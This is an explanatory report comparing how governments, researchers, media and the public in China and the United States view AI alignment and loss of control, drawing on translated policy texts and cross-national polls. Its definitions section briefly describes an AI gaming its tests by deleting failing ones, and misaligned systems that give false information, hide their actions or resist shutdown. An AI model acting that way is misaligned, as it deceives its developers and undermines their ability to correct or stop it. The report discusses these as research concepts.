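# Concern about AI alignment in China and the United States: governments, researchers, media and public

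## What is being compared, and in whose words

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its developers and users intend. People who worry about misalignment, the failure to do this, worry mostly that humans could lose the ability to direct or stop a highly capable system. Companies in the United States and China compete to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so attitudes in these two countries influence how carefully anyone builds it more than attitudes in most other countries do.

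Observers disagree about whether China worries about AI alignment in the way the United States does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, disputes this. He argues that when Chinese regulators write about AI safety, they put the political security of the regime first. Other evidence also conflicts. Chinese survey respondents are far more optimistic about AI than American ones, but DigiChina's *Forum* records that Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke publicly in July 2026 about the risk of losing control of it. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use one word for several dangers or treat a poll answer and a speech as the same sort of evidence.

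### Alignment and its neighbours

Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software, and scores each attempt by the share of automatic tests that the repaired program passes. Deleting the failing tests would earn a perfect score. The developers want working software, but training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a small case of misalignment.

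Here the developers can read the code, spot the trick and correct it, but the fear is that they could not do this with advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned system as one whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Such a system might give false information, conceal what it has done or resist shutdown. The report's definitions are useful for this comparison because its advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee.

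Loss of control has no single agreed definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a developer could not reliably shut down one model for a day, that would be loss of control only under the European definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also criticizes earlier works for never defining control itself. For comparing two countries, it is enough that the definitions share the idea of humans no longer being able to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a slower, "passive" kind, in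 which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions, without any system having undermined their control.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. Loss of control is one possible route to it, which some experts take seriously and others consider implausible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that losing control of a system need not end in extinction. AI could also cause extinction while under human control, since a terrorist might use it to design a pathogen. A survey question about extinction therefore measures something different from a question about control.

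"AI safety" is wider than all of these. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They list two kinds of malfunction, loss of control and ordinary unreliability. They count manipulation of opinion as malicious use and damage to the labour market as a systemic risk. The 2025 edition of their report also covered privacy and bias, but the 2026 edition left them out because its writers narrowed their scope. Most polls about AI focus on these other matters, such as jobs, privacy and disinformation, and someone who tells a pollster that AI makes them nervous may be worried about their salary rather than loss of control.

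Polls also tend to mix up optimism, the belief that AI does more good than harm, with concern, which is worry about a named danger. One person can hold both, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed and still fear the anaesthetic. So even in a country where optimism is high, a poll needs a specific question about loss of control to measure how many people fear it.

### Four Chinese words

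The technical word for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐), is the easiest term to compare. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2024), a Chinese-language survey of the field, defines it roughly as an American researcher would, as making the behaviour of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values. But *duiqi* is a specialist term. Officials can discuss the same danger without using it, and a search of government documents for *duiqi* alone would miss those discussions.

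*Shikong* (失控) means loss of control, and Chinese speakers use it for machines and people in general. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study of risk terms from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the word as applied to AI in the Chinese literature. The glossary gives it two dimensions. The first is that the thing itself fails to run according to set rules or human wishes, and the second is that humans lose their ability to operate and manage it. The first would cover a chatbot that malfunctions for an afternoon, so only the second comes close to what Bengio and colleagues describe.

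The English phrase "loss of control" can also mislead. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote a warning in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The warning is about terrorists acquiring that knowledge. The framework deals separately with humans losing control of AI, so anyone counting uses of the phrase would have to distinguish the two.

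*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is a standing demand of Chinese AI policy. The word usually appears in a set phrase. China Daily (2025), for example, reported that Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, called in November 2025 for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner". English readers are likely to take this as a call for human control over machines, which is sometimes what the speaker means. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among the other possible meanings. The preference for domestic technology is easiest to see outside AI. Bloomberg (2024) summarised a Party plan for an "independent and controllable" supply chain, where the worry was dependence on suppliers that China does not control.

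The hardest word is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against enemies and disorder. English speakers have to choose between the two words, while Chinese speakers can leave the meaning to context. Context often makes it clear. In CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a state research institute's report on governing AI *anquan*, the same two characters also form the ordinary terms for network security and data security. Where context does not make the meaning clear, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security", which is awkward but seems honest because it preserves the ambiguity.

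### One clause, two translations

In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party met for its Third Plenum, a gathering held about every five years to set economic and social policy. In the official English text of the resolution, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the CPC Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg summarized the same clause as an "AI security supervision system", while Sheehan translated it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Chinese word rendered as "safety" or "security" in these versions is *anquan*.

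The clause's meaning depends on whether *anquan* is read as safety or security. If it means safety, regulators would ask whether the product itself might hurt people, as they do when licensing medicines, and testing for behaviour outside human control would be central to their work. If it means security, they would look for adversaries such as hackers, foreign intelligence services or dissidents using chatbots. They could then carry out the clause in full by guarding models against theft and filtering political answers, without ever testing for loss of control.

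Sheehan infers from the surrounding text that the drafters had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. The clause comes after food and drug safety and the prevention of biological hazards, in a passage about emergencies and disaster relief, and the Party deals with the content of generative AI in another section. But the whole passage is in a chapter on national security, and the words just before the clause concern cybersecurity. The official translators were inconsistent, writing "safety" for food, "security" for the public and "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology within one paragraph. By Sheehan's account, later commentary from Party sources did not settle the meaning. An official explainer discussed employment, privacy and international norms, while an article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into frontier safety technology.

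A broader use of the word is well documented in technical standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of a draft on training data (*National Standard of the People's Republic of China*) that "safety and security" there includes both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. In commentary reported by China Daily, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory combined the two senses, giving the aims of Framework 2.0 as national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. He may well see these as one subject, so asking which of them he "really" meant may be a mistake.

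American officials also mix safety and security, although English has separate words for them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, required AI to be "safe and secure" and covered biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure in the same passage.

### Four groups in two political systems

This report compares four groups in each country: the government, researchers and companies, the media, and the public. The Chinese groups do not correspond exactly to the American ones. Framework 2.0 is evidence about both experts and officials, because research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it under the guidance of the internet regulator. China Daily is a state newspaper, so its articles may show what officials want foreigners to read as much as what journalists think.

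The groups also influence policy by different routes. Americans can vote out a legislator who ignores their fears, and between elections anyone with money or patience can lobby openly. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has published recommendations that Congress require audits and licences for advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists endorses bills and tracks them through committee. Company executives are heard most, and Sheehan says they often dominate the American debate.

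Chinese voters have no comparable means of replacing the national leadership. Business leaders have less room to shape public debate, but senior scientists have more. They fill the government's advisory bodies, and some lecture to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, at "collective study sessions". Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, led one on AI. The Party then publishes a summary, and analysts compare its wording with earlier texts for signs that the Party's position has changed. The specialist newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #20* does this for a later session. Experts also build institutions, such as China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examines. Its English name includes "Safety and Development", and its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*.

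Chinese policy reflects more than one man's opinions, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that intellectuals do much to inspire and frame it. Once the leadership has decided, however, it passes instructions down. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the Party group that leads the national legislature's standing committee met the day after the Third Plenum to study the resolution and praised it as a "programmatic document".

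The plenum resolution promises to build social expectations and the people's wisdom into reform, and a few lines later promises to "better guide public opinion". The Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan, the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议* (2025), go further and call for managing news and online opinion as one system. The public may still debate AI, but within limits that officials manage. Polls therefore need to be interpreted differently in the two countries. Public worry may be an early cause of policy in America but partly an effect of it in China, where the views of a few dozen senior scientists could be a better guide than polls to what the government does next.

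### What counts as showing concern

Official and company conduct can be ranked by the commitment it shows. Speech, such as a minister's remarks or a chief executive's interview, ranks lowest. Non-binding documents, such as Framework 2.0 or the AI risk management framework of America's standards agency, come next, followed by binding rules. A legislative spokesman was promising to move up to binding rules when he announced plans to amend China's Cybersecurity Law to deal with what China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) translates as "AI security risks". Enforcement and spending rank highest, as when a regulator blocks a product or a company moves staff and computing power to safety research.

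Each step up is harder to take and harder to fake, but the steps are not equally far apart in the two countries. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than Americans do. Four months after the standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, it had already drafted a list of standards to carry it out. A rule doesn't guarantee enforcement, however. CSET considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of its finished standard for generative AI, given how fiercely the companies compete. The grade also doesn't show what the concern is about, so a strictly enforced rule on political content is strong evidence of concern about political content, but not necessarily about alignment.

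Polls don't fit on this scale. Respondents answer a question somebody else chose, with nothing at stake and usually without having thought about it recently. A thousand such answers give an estimate of how many people share a worry, but little evidence of how strongly they feel it or whether they would act on it. A head of government giving a speech chooses the subject, and aides will have weighed the words, but the speech also has an audience and a purpose. Sheehan makes this point about the declaration on frontier AI that China signed at a British summit in 2023. Chinese leaders may have shared the fears in it, or they may have wanted to keep their place in the discussions. Poll answers are therefore fair evidence of opinion, if people answer frankly, but weak evidence of commitment. A speech is better evidence of what a government is willing to be held to in public than of what its leaders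 privately believe.

The claim that China cares less about AI safety than America is too vague to be true or false. A testable version has to state which group is more or less concerned than its counterpart, about which danger, and on what evidence. One such claim is that when the same pollster asks both publics the same question in the same month, a larger share of Americans than of Chinese expect humans to lose control of AI. Another is that Chinese law requires developers to test for loss of control before they release a model, and American federal law does not. Either claim could be false, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

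## Polls that put the same question to both countries

In three large polls since late 2024, Chinese respondents were far more favourable to AI than American respondents were. The gap ranged from 34 to 55 percentage points, depending on whether the pollster asked about benefits, trust or enthusiasm. The countries are closer on some narrower questions, and many Chinese respondents both welcome AI and worry about it. None of the pollsters asked whether AI would do what its developers intend, or whether people could stop it if it didn't.

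### Benefits against drawbacks

The best-known comparison comes from Ipsos, a polling company that has surveyed people about AI every year since 2022. It asks whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of data on AI, uses answers that Ipsos gathered from 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, a magazine essay on Chinese enthusiasm for AI, cites the index and gives the share who agreed as more than 85% in China and less than 45% in the United States. The average across countries was 59%.

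The Chinese data are the least documented part of this comparison. According to a footnote in the index, Ipsos itself supplied China's 2025 data, which may not appear in its published reports. China also seems to have been added to the 30 countries, since some of the index's charts show 31, including China. The footnote doesn't include the number of Chinese respondents or how Ipsos reached them.

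The statement is also about products and services, which most people probably take to mean chatbots, translation apps and recommendations, and it has no time frame. Someone who finds today's chatbots useful but expects a much more capable system in 2040 to be uncontrollable could agree with it.

Americans were already less favourable than the Chinese before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and before prominent American warnings about extinction in 2023, so neither can explain the original gap. In January 2022 Ipsos published results for the same statement, with 78% of Chinese and 35% of American respondents agreeing, a difference of 43 points. By Stanford HAI's count, the Chinese figure rose nine points between 2022 and 2025, which would put it at about 87%. The American figure has also risen but is still below 45%, so the gap remains more than 40 points.

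A second pollster asked about risks instead of drawbacks. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, using online panels (lists of people who have signed up to answer surveys). According to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), 69% of the Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of the Americans. KPMG's summary of the Chinese results, also titled *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), puts the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits at 10%, which leaves about a fifth who took neither side.

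The Chinese figure is at least 16 points lower here than in the Ipsos survey. The samples and dates differ, but the wording probably explains part of the difference. "Risks" is a stronger word than "drawbacks", and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters present to them. The 34-point gap between the two countries is still very large, and it is more useful than the Ipsos figure for judging attitudes to danger because respondents at least had to think about risks before they answered.

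Both polls have problems common to surveys in China. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys such as Melbourne's can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. The differences between countries remained, however, after the researchers controlled for age and education. Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that censorship makes it unwise to take Chinese acceptance of AI at face value.

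### Trust and enthusiasm

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports the largest gap, with 87% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans trusting AI. Edelman, a public relations company that publishes yearly surveys of trust, asked "How much do you trust the below technology?", with artificial intelligence as the technology, and counted the top four points on a nine-point scale as trust. It surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025, with samples matched to each country's population by age, gender and region. The margin of error is 3.1 points for each country.

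Edelman had asked the same question in November 2023. Trust has since risen nine points in China and two in the United States, so the gap has widened from 48 points to 55. The American increase could be due to sampling error alone.

People who say they trust AI might mean that its answers are accurate, that the company behind it will protect their data, or just that they like it. KPMG found that 68% of Chinese respondents were "willing to trust" AI, while Edelman's figure for China less than a year later was 87%. When the result depends this much on the question, arguments shouldn't rely heavily on the exact size of the gap between China and the United States.

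Chinese respondents also expressed high trust in other people in Edelman's survey. Asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, 88% named friends and family, 87% scientists or AI researchers, and 83% chief executives. The American figures were lower and varied more, at 71%, 53% and 27% respectively. The 87% of Chinese respondents who said they trusted AI therefore looks less remarkable than the same figure would in America. Part of the gap between the two countries in trust in AI may come from a greater general readiness in China to express trust.

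Chinese respondents were more divided on Edelman's question about the growing use of AI than on whether they trusted AI. In China, 54% said they embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it. In the United States, 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. About a third of respondents in each country chose the middle of the scale. The share of Chinese respondents who trusted AI was 33 percentage points higher than the share who embraced its growing use, so at least 33% must have trusted AI without embracing its growing use.

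Age explains little of the difference. Among Chinese respondents, trust was 88% for those aged 18 to 34 and 86% for those 55 and over. The American figures for the same groups were 40% and 23%. Too many young people in Edelman's Chinese sample would hardly change the result, because older Chinese respondents gave nearly the same answers. Edelman published no comparable breakdown for people who are poorly educated or rarely online, so the effect of underrepresenting them is unknown.

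The two countries are also unusual in opposite directions. Trust in AI was 39% in Germany and 36% in Britain, so Americans were within seven points of the Germans and 55 points from the Chinese. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, likewise groups Americans with Canadians, Australians and the British as more nervous and less excited than others. Any explanation specific to the United States, such as its politics or the warnings of its AI companies, would have to account for the similar answers from Germans and Britons.

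Stanford HAI reports that trust in AI at work is high in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as in China. This may be mostly because people in fast-growing economies expect more from new technology. Singapore fits this explanation less well, since it is very rich but also among the most optimistic countries that Ipsos surveys.

### The figures side by side

The table lists the questions that have figures for both countries. A plus sign means more Chinese than American respondents gave the answer, and a minus sign means the reverse.

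| Question | China | United States | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, published January 2022) | 78% | 35% | +43 |
| The same statement in 2025 (Ipsos, in Stanford HAI and Asterisk) | over 85% | under 45% | over +40 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 2024–25 (Gillespie and colleagues, as reported by Wang) | 69% | 35% | +34 |
| Trust AI, November 2023 (Edelman, calculated from the later change) | 78% | 30% | +48 |
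| Trust AI, October 2025 (Edelman) | 87% | 32% | +55 |
| Embrace the growing use of AI (Edelman) | 54% | 17% | +37 |
| Reject the growing use of AI (Edelman) | 10% | 49% | −39 |
| Trust scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI (Edelman) | 87% | 53% | +34 |
| Trust friends and family to tell the truth about generative AI (Edelman) | 88% | 71% | +17 |
| "People like me" will be left behind, low-income respondents (Edelman) | 36% | 65% | −29 |
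| The same, middle-income respondents (Edelman) | 25% | 50% | −25 |
| The same, high-income respondents (Edelman) | 21% | 47% | −26 |
| Business leaders aren't fully honest about job cuts (Edelman) | 39% | 70% | −31 |
| Trust is a reason for rarely or never using AI, among people who use it less than once a month (Edelman) | 43% | 70% | −27 |

### Nervousness

Ipsos asks people whether products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. According to Stanford HAI, China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement in 2025, and fewer than 50% of people in each were nervous, compared with an average of 52%. North American and European countries mostly combined low excitement with high nervousness. But across all the countries, a country's level of excitement was a poor predictor of its level of nervousness.

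The Melbourne study has better evidence on Chinese worries. KPMG reports that 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI and that 69% said the benefits outweighed the risks. Those shares add up to 136%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 36% of the Chinese sample held both opinions.

Many of the problems Chinese respondents reported or worried about involved false information. About half had experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI, and the most common was inaccurate output, at 62%. About 70% were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have generated it, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. 58% were concerned about AI-generated content or bots manipulating elections. This is surprising in a country whose voters can't replace the national leadership. Respondents may have been thinking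 of foreign elections, or may have agreed because the pollster named the danger.

Edelman asked people who used AI less than once a month why they used it so little, and their reasons were more alike in the two countries than the headline gap suggests. Distrust of the technology and concern about their data formed the leading group of reasons in both, by a wide margin in America but a narrow one in China, where 40% cited lack of interest or opportunity. Discomfort with new technology or not knowing where to start was slightly more common in China (15%) than in America (12%).

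### Jobs

Americans are more pessimistic than Chinese respondents about AI's effect on work. Ipsos found that 33% of Americans expected AI to make their own job better, compared with 40% across all countries. Stanford HAI lists China among the countries with more positive expectations for both individual jobs and the wider job market. Among Chinese respondents, 78% said AI would reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% worldwide. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, Americans were the most likely of any public to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

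Edelman asked respondents whether people like them were more likely to gain real advantages from generative AI or to be left behind. Among the richest quarter of Americans, 47% chose being left behind, compared with 36% of the poorest quarter of Chinese. Within each country, the poor were more pessimistic than the rich, by 15 points in China and 18 in the United States.

The two countries' answers were closer when Edelman asked employees what would make them more enthusiastic about AI. The options included high-quality training from their employer and confidence that the employer wanted to increase productivity rather than eliminate jobs. Each of these appealed to 66–69% of Chinese employees and 57–59% of Americans. The response to the second option suggests at least some concern about job cuts among Chinese employees, although people may welcome such reassurance without having been worried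 beforehand.

University College London's 2026 survey in China reportedly found that fewer than 10% of respondents were worried about their job prospects. It has no direct American counterpart, but the closest is the Pew Research Center's August 2024 survey, also in the index, in which 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate the difference, because the Chinese question was about people's own prospects and the American one was about the whole country over two decades. People are usually less worried about themselves than about their country. Across the countries in Ipsos's survey, only 11% thought it very likely that AI would replace their own job within five years.

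The London figure is also hard to reconcile with Edelman's finding that 36% of low-income Chinese respondents expected to be left behind. But the questions differ, and someone can expect to miss out on the gains from AI without expecting to lose a job. Asterisk raises another possibility, that optimism and fear can look the same to outsiders in people who lived through China's mass layoffs in the 1990s.

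### Regulation

Chinese support for AI regulation looks fairly close to the global average. KPMG found that 63% of Chinese respondents believed AI regulation was required. The figure for all 47 countries was 70%, according to *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, an article about the study in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. Chinese respondents were much more willing to trust AI, at 68% against 46% across all countries, but this enthusiasm did not come with much hostility to regulation.

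But 69% of the Chinese respondents also said that current safeguards were sufficient. By the same arithmetic, at least 32% must have believed both that regulation was required and that existing safeguards were enough. These beliefs are compatible, since respondents may think that the government has already made the rules AI needs, although only 49% of the Chinese respondents said they were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country.

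Americans seem less satisfied with regulation. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, which Stanford HAI reprints, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and the rest were unsure. Only 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries on the index's chart. In spring 2025, 44% told Pew that they trusted the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The polls were taken within a few months of each other, and the different question and pollster changed the result by 13 points.

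The Ipsos chart on trust in government does not include China. Edelman asked Americans, but not Chinese respondents, whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, and 24% of Americans did. Trust in government could explain much of the difference between the two countries' other answers, because someone who believes the state will keep AI in check has less reason to be nervous about it than someone who thinks no one will. The available figures are consistent with that explanation but are not enough to test it.

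### What the pollsters left out

Ipsos asked respondents about eleven statements on AI. Besides benefits, excitement and nervousness, the statements covered people's understanding of AI, its effect on their daily lives, data protection, discrimination and disclosure. The one closest to alignment was about trusting AI not to discriminate or show bias. A biased system is misaligned in a loose sense, because developers seldom intend their systems to be biased. But its developers could still correct it or switch it off, so a respondent can worry about bias without worrying about losing control of AI.

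Edelman asked whether generative AI would help or harm the climate, people's work lives, mental health, social divisions and poverty. AI could make any of these worse even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Edelman's question about trust doesn't separate people who fear losing control of AI from people who have been given false information by a chatbot.

The Melbourne researchers did ask about behaviour related to passive loss of control, which comes from relying on AI too much. KPMG reports that 78% of Chinese employees had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 73% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The worldwide figures in The New Times were 66% and 56%. Chinese employees also use AI more at work, which gives them more chances to do both. These figures describe habits and don't show whether employees fear where the technology is going.

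## Polls about losing control of AI and human extinction

The closest thing to a poll of both countries about losing control of AI is a survey of students at two Beijing universities, who answered translated versions of questions that Americans had answered about a year earlier. The students were much less likely than Americans to consider AI a threat to humanity or to want a pause in its development, but they were not less concerned on every question. An older Chinese survey with different wording found that most respondents saw an existential risk. Pollsters have since asked Americans many more questions about control and extinction, but little new evidence has come from China.

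### Students in Beijing

Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited them through "Treehole" platforms, online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). The two universities are China's most prestigious, so the respondents may include future officials and AI researchers. But as Corvino and Li warn, the results can't show what the wider Chinese population thinks.

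Most of the questions came from American polls, mainly one by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 American adults online in April 2023 and weighted the answers to represent the population. That poll repeated questions from YouGov, a polling company. The table compares the students' answers with the American figures that Corvino and Li cite. It omits two questions for which they give no close American equivalent.

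| Question | Students, April 2024 | Americans | Who was more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 58–61% (YouGov, 2023); 51% (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | Americans |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% (Ipsos, published January 2022, on benefits and drawbacks) | Americans |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% (YouGov, 2023, on whether extinction is very or somewhat likely) | Americans |
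| AI will become more intelligent than humans | 50% | 67% (Rethink Priorities, 2023, at least moderately likely) | Americans |
| AI's rank among likely causes of human extinction | Last | Last (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | Neither |
| Not much worried about AI's effects on their daily life | 49% | 72% (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | Students |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 82% (Harris-MITRE, 2022); 70% (Rethink Priorities, 2023); 55% (Monmouth, 2023) | Students |

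Americans were more concerned on four of the seven questions and the students on two. The count is of limited use because the questions vary in how relevant they are to alignment and in how closely the Chinese and American versions match.

The two polls asked similar questions about a pause. In March 2023 an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Of the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause, 43% opposed it and 21% were neutral or unsure. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% of Americans supported a pause, 25% opposed it and about 24% took neither side. The undecided groups were about the same size, so they can't explain the gap. Among those who took a side, 45% of the students and 67% of the Americans wanted a pause. However, the Americans answered within weeks of the letter, and the students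 answered a year later, when the idea was no longer news and no laboratory had adopted it.

The wording of the extinction questions differs more. The students were asked about worry that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", and Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement (17%), disagreement (64%) or neither (19%). YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, and 17% of respondents said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". The students' wording should have been easier to agree with, because a threat is less than extinction and people accept more readily that something could happen than that it is likely. Even if every neutral student had agreed, the total would have been 36%, still below the American 44%.

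The American figure is also uncertain. Rethink Priorities repeated the question with time limits of 10 and 50 years and, according to Corvino and Li, got lower estimates. Some of the people in YouGov's 44% were probably thinking of a more distant future. The students' question also had no time limit, so YouGov's version is still the better comparison.

The gap is less certain for the question about intelligence. Half of the students agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, 33% disagreed and 18% took neither side. The American figure of 67% includes people who considered this only "moderately likely", some of whom might have chosen a neutral answer on the students' scale. Among students who took a side, 61% agreed, about six points below the American figure.

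Many people would welcome AI surpassing humans, so expecting it doesn't imply worry. But people who doubt that it will happen have little reason to fear losing control, so some of the students may have been calm because they expected less from AI, not because they trusted engineers to control it. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than Peking University students to believe that it would surpass humans. If all the students answered both questions, at least 32% believed that AI would become more intelligent than humans but did not agree that it could threaten them.

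The ranking of causes of extinction is the weakest of these comparisons because a ranking doesn't show how much people fear each cause. The students ranked misaligned AI below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, and Americans also ranked AI last in a nearly identical question. Someone could rank AI last because they think it is harmless, or because they think the other causes are even more likely to kill everyone.

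Corvino and Li also asked the students to rank the risks of AI itself, but there are no American figures for comparison. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-place votes, at 27%, and existential risk came second. Counting lower rankings as well put misinformation ahead of existential risk. Only 17% of the students took existential risk seriously in the other question, but a minority would have been enough to put it second because the first-place votes were spread over several options.

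### Daily worry and regulation

The students appear more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives, but the size of the difference depends on how one treats the neutral answers. Only 49% of the students said they weren't much worried, against 72% of Americans, a gap of 23 points. Another 20% of the students were neutral and 31% were worried. At most 28% of Americans worried more than a little, so the gap between the worried groups could be as small as 3 points. Corvino and Li also describe the calmer students as "somewhat or not at all worried", although a student who is somewhat worried could reasonably belong to either group. The result is evidence against the idea that educated young Chinese people are untroubled by AI, but it doesn't show that the students were much more anxious than Americans.

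The students' most lopsided answer was on regulation, which 85% supported and 6% opposed. The summary at the top of the article misprints this 85% as 31%, and it misprints the 61% result of a question about cooperation as 7%. American support varies with what the pollster proposed. Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and Rethink Priorities found 70% with a similar framing. The students didn't have to choose an agency, so the fairest comparison is probably the Harris-MITRE poll, where support was 82%, three points lower than among the students.

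Corvino and Li note that in other countries people who are optimistic about AI usually want less regulation of it. The students did not fit that pattern. Their answers imply that at least 65% believed both that AI would do more good than harm and that the government should regulate it. But agreeing that the Chinese government should do something is also a politically comfortable answer in China. It is hard to tell how much of the 85% support for regulation is specific to AI without knowing how many students would also agree that the government should regulate, say, restaurants or video games.

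When its authors republished *Survey* on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research, a reader asked what justified the statement that the students were broadly less concerned than people in the United States and Europe. One author replied that the statement also rested on other Chinese polls, which consistently found low concern, and conceded that there was much less data from China. That seems a fair description. On its own, the student survey supports only the narrower claim that these students were less worried about extinction and less keen on a pause than American adults had been a year earlier.

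### Two earlier surveys by Zeng Yi

Two of those other polls come from Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. For the first, his centre used an online questionnaire and had collected 566 answers from across China by 4 April 2023, within a week of the open letter's publication. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports that 27% supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and another 6% supported a pause on all large models. The total of 33% is close to the 35% of students who wanted a pause a year later, so timing probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the students and the Americans.

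The answer options may have affected the result. In Zeng's survey, 31% of respondents opposed a pause, while 30% said they didn't believe it would be effective. People who wanted a pause but considered it hopeless could have chosen the second answer, and might have expressed support if the only options were support and opposition. The respondents were also unusual, since 92% already knew about "giant AI models" and many worked in the field.

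Supporters of a pause mentioned misuse, unemployment, lack of control, threats to human existence and models that nobody could explain, and a few feared that AI would enslave humanity. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks or that nobody could really stop development. One said that calling for a pause was "just a show". Others thought large models were overrated and the worry meaningless. So some Chinese respondents already knew the fears behind the American letter in the spring of 2023, and opposing the pause didn't necessarily mean dismissing them.

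Far more people wanted rules than a pause. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance found that 91% wanted to require an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model used in social services. Among practitioners who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause but 81% supported the framework. The framework's name is broad enough to cover privacy, bias or almost anything else, so the 91% can't be read as concern about losing control.

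Zeng's other survey included a more direct question about extinction, and the answers were very different from the students'. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires online and through WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT. About 29% of respondents worked in AI research or development. Zeng and Sun defined "strong AI" as AI that matches humans in every respect or surpasses them. Of all participants, 68% said that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, as did 72% of the 63 participants with honours from Chinese scientific associations.

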